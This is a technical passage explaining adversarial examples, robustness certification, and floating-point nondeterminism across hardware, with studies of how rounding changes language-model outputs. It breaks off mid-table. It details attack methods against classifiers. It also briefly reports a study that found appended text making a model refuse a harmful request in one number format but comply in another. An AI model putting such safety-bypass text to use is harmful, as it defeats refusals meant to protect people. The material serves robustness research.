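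Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1. The attack ensures this by writing each value as $\tfrac12(\tanh w + 1)$, which always lies in that range, and searching over $w$. It treats the values as continuous and rounds them to the 256 permitted levels only at the end. Rounding makes the adversarial example slightly worse, but a further search over neighbouring levels can correct this.

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary put the tie into the problem as a strict condition. Their closest flip point between classes $i$ and $j$ is the solution of

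$$\min_{\hat x} \|\hat x - x\| \quad \text{such that} \quad f_i(\hat x) = f_j(\hat x), \quad f_i(\hat x) > f_k(\hat x) \ \text{ for all other } k.$$

The last condition ensures that the tie is for first place. Solving the problem once for each rival gives a list of distances. In one of their examples, a network read a handwritten 8 as a 3 with a probability of 98%. The closest flip point between 3 and 8 was 0.16 away, and the next closest, between 3 and 5, was 0.56 away. These distances are in 100 wavelet coefficients, which summarise the picture, so they aren't comparable with distances in pixels. Extra conditions can keep the answer meaningful for other data, for example by requiring that a personal record has exactly one marital status. The problem is still non-convex, so the distance the solver returns is again an upper bound.

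### Searching with labels alone

These methods need the network's gradients, but an outsider who queries a model over the internet may see only its answers. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, showed how to estimate the missing direction from answers alone. The attack starts from any input with a different label and uses binary search along the line to the original until it is almost on the boundary. There it tries $B$ small random steps $s\,u_b$, where each $u_b$ is a random vector of length 1, and records $\varphi = +1$ if the label still differs from the original and $-1$ if it has changed back. The average

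$$\frac1B \sum_{b=1}^B \varphi(x_t + s\,u_b)\,u_b$$

points roughly straight across the boundary. The attack takes a step in that direction, returns to the boundary by binary search towards the original, and repeats.

HopSkipJumpAttack has to keep returning close to the boundary, because elsewhere every small step would return the same label and the average would contain no information. The earlier Boundary Attack also moved along the boundary, but it proposed random steps towards the original and discarded any that no longer produced the wrong label. HopSkipJumpAttack uses both outcomes and needs far fewer queries. Chen and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients and suitable step sizes, the path converges to a point where the line to the original meets the boundary at a right angle. The nearest boundary point has that property, but points farther away may have it too.

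### Robust accuracy at a fixed budget

Most published results report robust accuracy at a fixed budget $\varepsilon$ rather than distances. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and that no allowed change of size $\varepsilon$ or less can flip. These are the correctly classified inputs that lie more than $\varepsilon$ from the boundary, so one run of FAB or DeepFool estimates robust accuracy at every budget, whereas an attack with a fixed budget has to run again for each.

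The standard attack of the second kind is projected gradient descent (PGD), a repeated version of the fast gradient sign method. For an L-infinity budget, each step is

$$x^{(k+1)} = P\big(x^{(k)} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla L(x^{(k)})\big),$$

where $L$ is a loss to increase, $\eta$ is the step size and $P$ clips every value to within $\varepsilon$ of the original and to the valid range. PGD has no reason to stop at the boundary. It keeps raising the loss and may end deep inside a wrong class.

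A failed attack doesn't show that the input is safe. Attacks can only lower the measured robust accuracy, so each measurement is an upper limit on the true value, and a weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traced many inflated scores to PGD's fixed step size and its use of the cross-entropy loss.

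The loss can fail for a purely numerical reason. With two classes, the slope of the cross-entropy loss is the slope of the gap multiplied by $1 - p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class. For a large gap $g$, $1 - p_y$ is about $e^{-g}$. The attack uses only the sign of the slope, so a tiny slope does no harm by itself. But beyond a gap of about 100 nats, $1 - p_y$ is too small for FP32 to represent, so it becomes zero and the attack stops moving. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant can cause this without changing any decision. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 model whose slopes were zero for almost every pixel value, and dividing its logits by a constant made PGD far more effective.

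AutoAttack combines four attacks, and an input counts as robust only if none of them changes the model's decision. Two of the attacks use a version of PGD that halves its step size when progress stalls and then restarts from the best point so far. One of these uses the cross-entropy loss. The other uses a loss that divides the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest other logit by the difference between the highest and third-highest logits, so rescaling the logits does not change it. The remaining two attacks are FAB and Square Attack, which makes random changes to the input and uses the model's scores but not its gradients.

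Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models. In 13 cases, robust accuracy was more than 10 percentage points below the published figure, and in 8 of those it was more than 30 points below. Three of the CIFAR-10 models, all tested at 8/255, show why a single attack isn't enough to measure robustness.

| Model | No attack | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, rescaled gap | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Published |
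|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89.69% | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% | 62.5% |
| B | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| C | 93.79% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% | 15.5% |

The attacks give similar results for model A. Model B looks very robust under the cross-entropy attack but has no robustness under two of the others. For model C, the misleading results come from FAB and Square Attack.

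The smallest adversarial examples are also the least dependable, because they lie on or very near the boundary, where a small variation in the model is likely to undo the flip. Croce and Hein therefore left out FAB, which returns such points, when they tested models that add randomness to their computation.

### The scores in 2026

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks models by robust accuracy, which it first measures with AutoAttack and corrects when a stronger attack becomes known. On CIFAR-10, the leading model has 73.71% robust accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and 93.68% accuracy without an attack. The best model that Croce and Hein tested in 2020, model A, had 59.53% robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the leading model has 42.66% robust accuracy and 75.22% accuracy without an attack. Both leading models date from 2023 or 2024 and were trained with tens or hundreds of millions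 of synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists them in first place.

AutoAttack can itself be too weak. A method called MeanSparse reached 75.28% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 44.78% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, which put it first on both leaderboards. An attack adapted to MeanSparse reduced its accuracy to 73.10% and 42.25%, below that of the leading methods.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models from RobustBench with ordinary models to measure the drawbacks of robustness. The last column below shows the average accuracy lost on unaltered pictures, compared with normal training of the same or a closely related network design. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

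| Benchmark | Budget | Best robust accuracy | Average accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 73.71% | 7.59 points |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 87.28% | 3.50 points |
| CIFAR-100 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 42.66% | 17.47 points |
| ImageNet | L-infinity, 4/255 | 62.12% | 8.52 points |

The L2 and ImageNet scores come only from AutoAttack, so a better attack may lower them, as one did for MeanSparse. Even on CIFAR-10, about a fifth of the test pictures that the leading model classifies correctly lie within eight brightness steps of the boundary.

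### Lower bounds from the slope

Proofs work from the other side. The simplest is the bound $g/L$ that came up earlier. It applies when the gap between the winner and a rival is Lipschitz with constant $L$, meaning that $|g(x) - g(x')| \le L\|x - x'\|$ for all $x$ and $x'$. If $x'$ lies on the boundary with that rival, then $g(x') = 0$, and so

$$g(x) = |g(x) - g(x')| \le L\,\|x - x'\|, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \|x - x'\| \ge \frac{g(x)}{L}.$$

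The formula is the first-order distance with the slope at $x$ replaced by the steepest slope anywhere, which makes it a guaranteed lower bound on the distance to the boundary. With several rival classes, the smallest of their bounds applies.

In the toy case, the slope at any point equals the point's distance from the origin, so no single $L$ bounds it over the whole plane. Within a distance $r$ of the start, however, the slope is at most $\sqrt5 + r$. The decision therefore cannot flip within that distance if $r(\sqrt5 + r) < 1$, which holds for every $r$ below 0.382. Since the decision does flip at a point 0.485 away, the distance to the boundary lies between 0.382 and 0.485. The true value is 0.483.

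For a network, the simplest valid $L$ is the product of the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a vector. This product is often far too large, because the next layer may shrink the direction that one layer stretches most. For example, if one layer multiplies its two inputs by 10 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 10, the two layers together leave the input unchanged. The smallest valid $L$ is therefore 1, but the product is 10 × 10 = 100, which makes the guaranteed distance a hundred times too small.

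A local constant, valid only near $x$, is much tighter but intractable to compute exactly for general networks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) estimates it from the slopes at random nearby points and calls the resulting distance the CLEVER score. On most ImageNet pictures, the score was slightly below the distance that the Carlini–Wagner attack found, which suggests that the attack was close to the best possible. On some pictures, the score exceeded the size of a successful attack, which a true lower bound cannot do, so CLEVER only estimates the bound.

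### Certificates from random noise

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoid the network's own slope by building a new classifier around it. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every input value, many times over, and returns the class that the network chooses most often. If the top class has probability $p_A$ under the noise and the runner-up has $p_B$, no change with an L2 norm below

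$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can alter the smoothed decision. Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.05$,

$$R = 0.25 \times (1.282 + 1.645) = 0.73.$$

This is another form of the Lipschitz bound. Among classifiers that give class A probability $p_A$ under the noise, this probability falls fastest as the input moves if the boundary is flat and at right angles to the movement. For such a classifier, $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ is the distance to the boundary divided by $\sigma$, so it falls by $1/\sigma$ per unit of movement. In general, $\Phi^{-1}$ of any class's probability can't change faster than that, so the difference between two classes can't change faster than $2/\sigma$. Dividing the difference by $2/\sigma$ gives $R$. Cohen and colleagues also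 prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from the two probabilities alone.

The method works for a network of any size or design, but it certifies only the smoothed classifier, and the original network remains as fragile as before. The probabilities are estimated by sampling, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence. Sampling also limits the radius. If 100,000 noisy copies all receive class A, then $p_A$ is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, and the certified radius is $3.8\sigma$. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) puts the practical limit at about $4\sigma$.

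Certifying a larger radius requires stronger noise, which hides more of the picture. On ImageNet in 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of pictures at a radius of 0.5 with a noise level of 0.25, and 12% at a radius of 3 with a noise level of 1. Accuracy without an attack dropped from 67% at the lower noise level to 44% at the higher one. These certificates are hard to compare with leaderboard scores because the certificates use the L2 norm and the leaderboard uses L-infinity. An L2 change of 0.5, spread evenly over a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, moves each value by a third of a brightness step, whereas the leaderboard's budget for ImageNet allows each value to move by four steps.

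### Checking every case

A complete verifier takes a network, an input and a radius, and determines whether any change within the radius flips the decision. For ReLU networks this is possible because the network is linear once it is settled which ReLUs are on and which are off. The verifier can encode each ReLU, $y = \max(0, z)$, with a variable $a$ that is either 0 or 1. If $z$ stays between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$ for every change within the radius, the conditions are

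$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le u\,a, \qquad y \le z - l(1-a).$$

Setting $a = 1$ forces $y = z$, and setting $a = 0$ forces $y = 0$. A solver for mixed-integer linear programs then searches for a combination of settings that produces a tie. A ReLU that can't switch within the radius doesn't need this variable, so small radii are easier to check. Each of the other ReLUs can double the number of cases, so 20 of them allow about a million combinations. A good solver rules out many of these at once.

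Repeating the same check at different radii, halving the interval each time, narrows down the distance to any desired precision. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) used exact methods to find the smallest changes that would produce each of nine wrong labels for ten inputs, so that researchers could measure how far an attack's results are from the optimum. The computation required rises steeply with the size of the network. When Cohen and colleagues reviewed the field in 2019, no complete method had handled networks with more than about 100,000 activations, and those networks needed a form of training that limited what they could learn.

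Conservative verifiers need less computation than exact ones because they track a region that is certain to contain every reachable activation, instead of the exact set. They never certify an input wrongly, but they may fail to certify one that is safe. For example, if a value $z$ lies between −1 and 1, simple interval arithmetic places $z - z$ between −2 and 2, because it treats the two terms as independent. Training a network with the verifier in mind can keep this overestimate small. On handwritten digits with a perturbation budget of 0.3, Croce and Hein cite a model with a proven robust accuracy of 93.32%, and AutoAttack reduced the same model's accuracy to 93.96%. Its true robust accuracy therefore lies between these two figures, which are 0.64 points apart, provided that the proof, which assumes exact arithmetic, still holds when the arithmetic is rounded.

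### Moving the weights instead of the input

A decision can also flip when the network's weights change, for example when someone stores them in a coarser number format. For a linear gap $g = w \cdot x + b$, the smallest change to the input that brings the gap to zero has size $|g|/\|w\|_2$, and the smallest such change to the weights has size $|g|/\|x\|_2$. In the first worked example, with $w = (3, 4)$, $b = -5$ and $x = (1.2, 0.4)$, the gap is 0.2 and the input has length 1.265. The smallest change to the weights therefore has size $0.2/1.265 = 0.158$ and moves them to $(2.85, 3.95)$.

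Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, extend this to one layer of a deep network. Let the layer multiply an incoming vector $z$ by a matrix $W$, and let $m$ be the amount by which the product $Wz$ has to move for the later layers to output a chosen set of logits. The change $\Delta W$ must satisfy $\Delta W z = m$, and the smallest one is

$$\Delta W^* = \frac{m z^\top}{\|z\|_2^2}, \qquad \|\Delta W^*\|_F = \frac{\|m\|_2}{\|z\|_2},$$

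where the Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The proof is short. Any other solution equals $\Delta W^*$ plus a matrix $Q$ with $Qz = 0$. Such a $Q$ is perpendicular to $\Delta W^*$, so its squared size simply adds to the total, and the minimum has $Q = 0$.

The smallest change $m$ to the logits that closes a gap $g$ lowers the winning logit by $g/2$ and raises the runner-up by $g/2$, so $\|m\|_2 = g/\sqrt2$. The smallest change to the last layer's weights that produces $m$ has norm $g/(\sqrt2\,\|z\|_2)$, where $z$ is the layer's input. Evans and Tanner also derive a Lipschitz bound for weights, $\|\Delta\theta\|_2 \ge g/(\sqrt2\,L_\theta)$, where $\Delta\theta$ is the change to all the weights and $L_\theta$ limits how fast the logits can change with the weights. For the last layer alone, $L_\theta = \|z\|_2$, so the lower bound equals the exact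 minimum.

The calculation is harder for earlier layers because the formula requires the later layers to be locally invertible, so that one can work back from the chosen logits to $m$. The result is also exact only for those logits, and other logits that flip the decision might need a smaller change. Evans and Tanner tested the formula on a small five-layer network by training one layer at a time to flip a decision while penalising large changes. The predicted minimum was 0.421 for the first layer and about 0.105 for each of the last two. Every change that flipped the decision was larger than the predicted minimum, and the smallest in the last two layers were close to it, at 0.110 and 0.112.

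For Microsoft's language model Phi-2, Evans and Tanner replaced the inverse with a linear approximation. The results suggest that the model's later layers are more sensitive to weight changes than its earlier ones. They also studied low-rank compression, which replaces a weight matrix with a simpler one built from fewer independent directions. Under the linear approximation, about 1,900 directions appeared to be enough to leave the outputs unchanged on the samples they considered, while the more conservative Lipschitz bound required about 2,100. Neither number is guaranteed to be enough, because the Lipschitz constant was itself an estimate.

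## Why does the same model give different numbers on different machines?

A network's scores can differ between machines even when its weights and input are the same. *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* (Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme, 2023) gives an example in which a model assigns the label "Shirt" a probability of 0.98742348 on two Intel processors and 0.98742346 on an AMD processor. The machines are working correctly, but they add the same numbers in different orders, and in floating-point arithmetic the order affects the result.

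### The order of a sum

Just above 1, neighbouring BF16 numbers are $2^{-7} = 0.0078125$ apart. Adding $2^{-8}$ to 1 lands exactly halfway between 1 and the next number, and the standard rule for ties chooses the neighbour whose last bit is 0, which is 1. Adding $2^{-8}$ a second time has the same result:

$$(1 + 2^{-8}) + 2^{-8} \to 1 + 2^{-8} \to 1.$$

If the two small numbers come first, their sum is a full step and nothing is lost:

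$$1 + (2^{-8} + 2^{-8}) = 1 + 2^{-7} = 1.0078125.$$

Floating-point addition is non-associative, so moving the brackets can change the result. Rounding error can also build up. In BF16, adding $2^{-8}$ to 1 still gives 1 after 256 repetitions, whereas adding the 256 small numbers together first and then adding 1 gives 2.

*CertiSum* (2026) states the general rule for one addition. If $\mathrm{fl}$ stands for rounding to the nearest representable number, then

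$$\mathrm{fl}(a+b) = (a+b)(1+\delta), \qquad |\delta| \le u,$$

where $u$ is half the step just above 1. That is about 0.4% in BF16 and 0.000006% in FP32. The error $\delta$ depends on how far $a+b$ lies from the nearest representable number, so a different order produces different intermediate sums and different errors.

More digits make these differences smaller but don't remove them. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, the order of addition changes the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16 but not in FP32, and changes the sum of 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 in both. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, Horace He took eight numbers whose exact sum is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different results, all within $10^{-16}$ of zero.

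### Blocks in a matrix multiplication

Every entry of a matrix product is a sum of products, often thousands of them. Software usually splits the matrices into blocks that fit into the processor's fast memory, multiplies the blocks and accumulates the results, so it rarely adds the products from first to last. The best block size depends on the chip. On one Intel server processor, for example, the library OpenBLAS uses blocks of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers and works through them in pieces of 16 by 4. As Möller and colleagues pointed out in 2025, the specification that such libraries follow defines the inputs and outputs of each operation but not the order of the steps. Different libraries therefore group the additions differently.

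On a GPU, the hardware determines part of the order in which numbers are added. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) describes this order in tensor cores, the circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers. On an Nvidia A100, a BF16 unit adds eight products to a running total in one operation, and a single instruction chains two such operations. Software decides how to combine the instructions but can't change the order inside them, and other GPU generations may group the products differently.

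Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* by computing the squared Frobenius norm (the sum of the squared entries) of a 100 by 100 matrix whose entries all equal 0.01. The exact answer is $10{,}000 \times 0.01^2 = 1$. An A100 returned 0.99999994 and the newer H100 returned 0.99999905, which are 1 and 16 FP32 steps below 1.

The A100's result is as accurate as FP32 allows. FP32 can't represent 0.01 exactly, and with the slightly smaller number it stores instead, the true sum is 0.999999955. The nearest FP32 number to that is 0.99999994. The remaining 15 steps on the H100 come from rounding during the addition.

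Möller and colleagues (2025) report deviations of about $6 \cdot 10^{-10}$ between libraries for the product of two random 1,000 by 1,000 matrices with entries between 0 and 1. This figure must be an average or some other scaled measure. The entries of the product are close to 250, where neighbouring FP32 numbers are 0.000015 apart, so two results for a single entry can't differ by as little as the reported figure.

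### A survey of 75 machines

Schlögl and colleagues ran image classifiers on 75 hardware configurations, 64 with CPUs and 11 with GPUs, using the same software version. For one model and one input, the 75 machines produced up to 26 different vectors of class probabilities. The CPUs alone produced between 3 and 16, depending on the model, and no two GPUs produced the same vector.

On CPUs, the main cause was the width of the SIMD instructions, which process several numbers at once. Wider instructions split a long sum into more partial sums. Results from two-core machines fell into five groups that matched the processors' SIMD features. With 16 cores, only three groups remained. According to Schlögl and colleagues, this is because each core's share of the work becomes too small for the widest instructions, so newer chips compute in the same way as older ones.

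On GPUs, the main cause was the choice of convolution algorithm. At each position in the image, a convolution adds up the products of filter weights and pixel values. Software can compute these sums directly or as a matrix multiplication. It can also use a Fourier transform or Winograd's method, which transforms the image and filter to reduce the number of multiplications. All of these methods give the same result in exact arithmetic, but the transforms add their own rounding steps.

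TensorFlow, the software used in this study, timed every available algorithm once just before the first prediction and used the fastest for each layer. On two Nvidia GPUs, a GTX 1650 and an RTX 2070, it chose the same algorithm for the first 15 convolutions of one network. At the 16th, it used a different version of matrix multiplication on each GPU, but the results were identical. The outputs began to differ in the last three convolutions, where TensorFlow switched to Winograd's method only on the GTX 1650.

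Even a single GPU may give different numbers from run to run, because load on the machine can change which algorithm is fastest and therefore selected. Over 33 runs of the same model and input, an Nvidia P100 used six different sequences of algorithms and produced four different outputs. In the whole study, 39 of 99 GPU outputs were not repeatable.

The survey also followed the deviations layer by layer through one network. They were present after the first convolution, and new ones arose only in convolutions and in layers that rescale the values. ReLU layers reduced them, since two slightly different negative numbers both become zero. At one convolution, results that had differed became identical again, so a deviation doesn't necessarily reach the output.

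The number of different outputs a network produces across machines is a poor guide to how easily its decisions will flip. On a set of CPU configurations, the same network produced nine different outputs in FP32 but only three in FP16 and four in 64-bit arithmetic. A coarse format like FP16 can produce fewer different outputs because nearby results round to the same number. Any deviation that remains is at least one FP16 step, which is much larger than a step in FP32.

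### Batch size and the number of GPUs

GPU threads finish in an unpredictable order, and adding their contributions as they arrive makes results unrepeatable. These atomic additions are a common explanation for changing results, but when He multiplied the same two BF16 matrices a thousand times on a GPU, the bits were identical every time. The article by Thinking Machines reports that the usual computation of a language model's output contains no atomic additions. Cankaya found a few exceptions in code that unpacks weights stored as integers. Qwen 3 8B gave repeatable results with one such routine and varying results with another.

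The batch size does vary on a public server. Suppose a GPU has to compute a result matrix of 1,024 by 1,024 entries, and each core handles a tile of 128 by 128. That makes only 64 tiles, so more than half of an H100's 132 active cores would be idle. To use them, a library can split each long sum between several cores and add the partial results at the end. A larger batch produces enough tiles to occupy the cores, so each sum can stay on one core. The way the terms in each user's sums are grouped therefore depends on how many other requests the server is handling.

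He demonstrated this with deliberately extreme numbers, computing the first row of a matrix product once by itself and once as part of the full product. The two results differed by as much as 1,669.25. The products in each sum were as large as a million. They mostly cancelled, but partial sums could reach about a billion, where neighbouring FP32 numbers are 64 apart, so the largest difference was about 26 of those steps.

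In Cankaya's tests on language models, the results depended on the size of the batch but never on the content of the other requests in it. Neighbouring batch sizes, such as 4 and 5, sometimes gave identical results. For prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, the differences disappeared, apparently because the library used the same routine for every batch size.

*On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* (2025) describes the differences between single and batched products as small but consistent, and criticises the common practice of treating them as independent random noise. Averaging repeated runs with the same settings would not remove these differences.

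Splitting a model across several GPUs affects its numbers only if it divides the sums. In tensor parallelism, each GPU computes part of every layer, and adding the partial results changes how the additions are grouped. In pipeline parallelism, each GPU computes whole layers and passes the result on. Cankaya ran a model this way on one, two and four A100s and got the same output each time. Yuan and colleagues found that token probabilities tended to vary more with four GPUs than with two, and more with small batches than with large ones, especially in BF16.

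### Roundings that differ

Besides the order of addition, the number of rounding steps can change. A compiler, the program that translates a model into instructions for the chip, may merge a multiplication and an addition into one instruction that rounds once instead of twice. Take $x = 1.0078125$ in BF16 and compute $x^2 - 1.015625$. The exact square is about 1.015686. If the machine rounds it to BF16 first, it becomes 1.015625 and the answer is 0. The merged instruction subtracts from the exact square and returns 0.000061. Merging larger operations can similarly remove the rounding that happens when a GPU stores an intermediate result.

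Exponentials and square roots can also differ between machines. The floating-point standard doesn't fix the last digit of the result for functions such as the exponential, and GPUs compute some functions with approximate circuits. Cankaya tested several of these circuits on Nvidia GPUs and found errors of up to 2 ULP.

Some GPU modes discard digits to save time. TF32, available on Nvidia GPUs since the A100's generation, uses only the first 10 of the 23 fraction bits of an FP32 number. In PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, TF32 is off by default for matrix multiplications and on for convolutions (PyTorch documentation, *Numerical accuracy*, 2026). A network that nominally runs in FP32 may therefore do much of its arithmetic with fewer digits.

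In a question on PyTorch's forum, *Considerable absolute error in torch.matmul*, a user multiplied a matrix by another made of zeros and a single 1, which should copy a row. On the GPU, 2.1614 came out as 2.1621. TF32 numbers in this range are about 0.002 apart, and 2.1621 is the nearest to 2.1614.

Chips from different manufacturers can also round in different directions. In its TF32 mode, AMD's MI300 rounds down as it accumulates a sum. According to PyTorch, this causes a small negative bias that Nvidia's chips don't have.

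A software update can change a model's numbers even on the same type of GPU. Cankaya found that a language model's internal vectors changed by 1 to 5% between versions 11.8 and 12.1 of CUDA, Nvidia's software for GPU computing. The update had changed which routines the library selected, and the differences accumulated from layer to layer. Between versions 12.8 and 12.9, the vectors were identical to the last bit.

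Cankaya ranks the number format as the largest cause, followed by the software used for attention and then the type of GPU. Batch size and tensor parallelism have smaller effects. The ranking is rough, but there is strong evidence that the list of causes is nearly complete for the systems studied. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia GPUs on an ordinary CPU. For one attention block and a text of 4,000 tokens, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate numbers exactly.

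A fixed order of addition makes one implementation repeatable, but two implementations with different fixed orders can still give different answers. *CertiSum* discusses a stricter remedy, which is to add the terms in an accumulator wide enough to hold the exact sum and round only once, at the end. The order then has no effect on the result if the machines add the same terms.

### One model, many decision functions

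In principle, a set of trained weights $\theta$ defines a single function from inputs to scores. In their 2026 paper, Möller and colleagues write the scores as $f_\theta(x; h)$ instead, where $h$ is the hardware, and the predicted class as

$$F_\theta(x; h) = \arg\max_i f_\theta(x; h)_i.$$

A trained model computes nearly the same decision function in every execution environment, and in some environments the functions may be exactly equal. An A100 and a virtual GPU running on the same kind of chip gave identical results for the image classifier ResNet-18 but different results for two other classifiers. The execution environment therefore includes the software around the chip as well as the chip itself.

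For two classes, let $g(x)$ be the gap in exact arithmetic, positive for one class and negative for the other, and let $e_h(x)$ be the total rounding error in environment $h$. The computed gap is $g(x) + e_h(x)$, so the boundary in that environment lies where $g(x) = -e_h(x)$. Two environments can therefore disagree about an input only if

$$|g(x) + e_{h_1}(x)| \le |e_{h_1}(x) - e_{h_2}(x)|.$$

The gap computed in one environment must be no larger than the difference between the two errors. Schlögl and colleagues found that so few labels changed on ordinary inputs that the deviations did not show up in a model's test accuracy. In their second example, found by a deliberate search, the two Intel processors give "Shirt" with a probability of 0.50000011, while the AMD processor gives "Coat" with 0.49999996.

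## How often does rounding alone change a language model's answer?

Rounding almost never changes an image classifier's decision on an ordinary picture, but the classifier makes only one decision per picture. A language model makes a decision for every token it writes, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, so once rounding changes one token, two runs of the same model are continuing different texts.

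Suppose rounding flips each token with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that two runs agree on all of the first $n$ tokens is $(1-p)^n$. With $p = 0.001$, that is 90% for 100 tokens, 37% for 1,000 tokens and 0.005% for 10,000. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, often produce thousands of tokens per question, so even this small flip rate would make most pairs of runs diverge.

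Once two runs of a model produce different tokens, their outputs rarely match again. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model a set of chat requests one at a time, then repeated them on a server handling six requests per second. The two answers to a request usually matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, and some matched for all 512. In most answers, almost no tokens matched between the first difference and the second.

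Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times under greedy decoding. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". These don't contradict each other, since Queens is part of New York City. After 1,000 tokens there were 80 different texts, and the most common one occurred 78 times.

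### How many texts change

In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, changing the batch size altered the first token in 2.1% of BF16 runs, and 25% of runs had produced a different token by the 20th. The figures for FP16 were 0.4% and 3.6%. In FP32, none of the 5,610 inputs given to each model produced a different token.

Khan and R (2026), in *Vega-Fafnir*, compared several ways of running a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on one GPU in BF16. Their reference run processed each prompt alone and generated one token at a time, up to 128 tokens. Repeating the reference run changed none of 60 outputs. Padding the prompt with filler to a standard length changed 68% of 150 outputs, and running four prompts together changed 69%. They also tested speculative decoding, a popular way to save time in which software guesses several tokens ahead and the model checks all the guesses in one pass. In exact arithmetic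 it gives the same text as greedy decoding, but it changed 60% of outputs.

With speculative decoding, 32% of the outputs had diverged by token 64 and 60% by token 128. That is a flip rate of about 0.6 to 0.7% per token, and at that rate fewer than 1 in 300 texts of 1,000 tokens would match. Larger models may well diverge less often, since they tend to assign a higher probability to their top choice for the next word.

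The flips occurred at near-ties, as expected. The reference's logit gap was at most 0.375 nats at all 296 first differences, but at only 11% of positions overall. The median gap at the first differences was 0.125 nats, which is one BF16 step for logits between 16 and 32.

Changing the number format has a similar effect. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same models on the same hardware in BF16 and FP16, and between 49% and 100% of the outputs differed, depending on the model and the task. For the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, 59 of 100 outputs differed, and in 30 of those the top two tokens were exactly tied in BF16. BF16 had rounded away any difference between them, which FP16 may preserve because it has three more binary digits of precision. Among comparable prompts whose outputs agreed, the median gap between the top two tokens was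 5.9 nats.

An often-quoted danger of switching formats is that a model may refuse a harmful request in one format and comply in another. In *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for text that would cause this disagreement between BF16 and FP16 when appended to a harmful request. They found such text for 84% of requests on average. When they tried random text instead, the formats disagreed for 2% of requests on one model and for none on another. The 84% figure therefore has little bearing on ordinary prompts.

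### How many answers change

Even when a model's text changes, its answer often stays the same. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested two models on the 1,319 school mathematics questions in the GSM8K test set at three levels of server load, keeping everything else the same.

| Model | Text changed | Final answer changed | Accuracy at the three loads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 790 problems (60%) | 33 problems (2.5%) | 93.71%, 93.93%, 94.01% |
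| Llama-3.1-70B | 484 problems (37%) | 16 problems (1.2%) | 94.69%, 94.92%, 94.62% |

Accuracy varied by only 0.3 points for either model, because some answers changed from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. A stable benchmark score can therefore hide a fair number of individual changes.

Du and colleagues found the same pattern in programming problems. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote identical text in BF16 and FP16 for only 26% of the problems, but its two programs both passed or both failed in 97.6% of cases. On GSM8K, however, 19% of the same model's answers switched between right and wrong. That is many times the rate Xin and colleagues found, but Du and colleagues used a much smaller model and prompted it without the chat format it was trained on. I don't expect any single rate to hold across models and tasks.

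The largest effects so far come from reasoning models on hard problems. Yuan and colleagues tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in a paper later titled *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Two were reasoning models, allowed up to 32,768 tokens per answer, and two were ordinary chat models, allowed up to 2,048. Each model answered the same questions under greedy decoding in 12 configurations: two types of GPU (L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. They ran the whole procedure in each of BF16, FP16 and FP32.

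The table gives their results on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition math problems. The accuracy columns show the standard deviation over the 12 configurations, in percentage points. For length, they calculated the standard deviation in tokens for each problem and averaged over the problems.

| Model | Accuracy, BF16 | FP16 | FP32 | Length, BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 | 5,990 | 0 |
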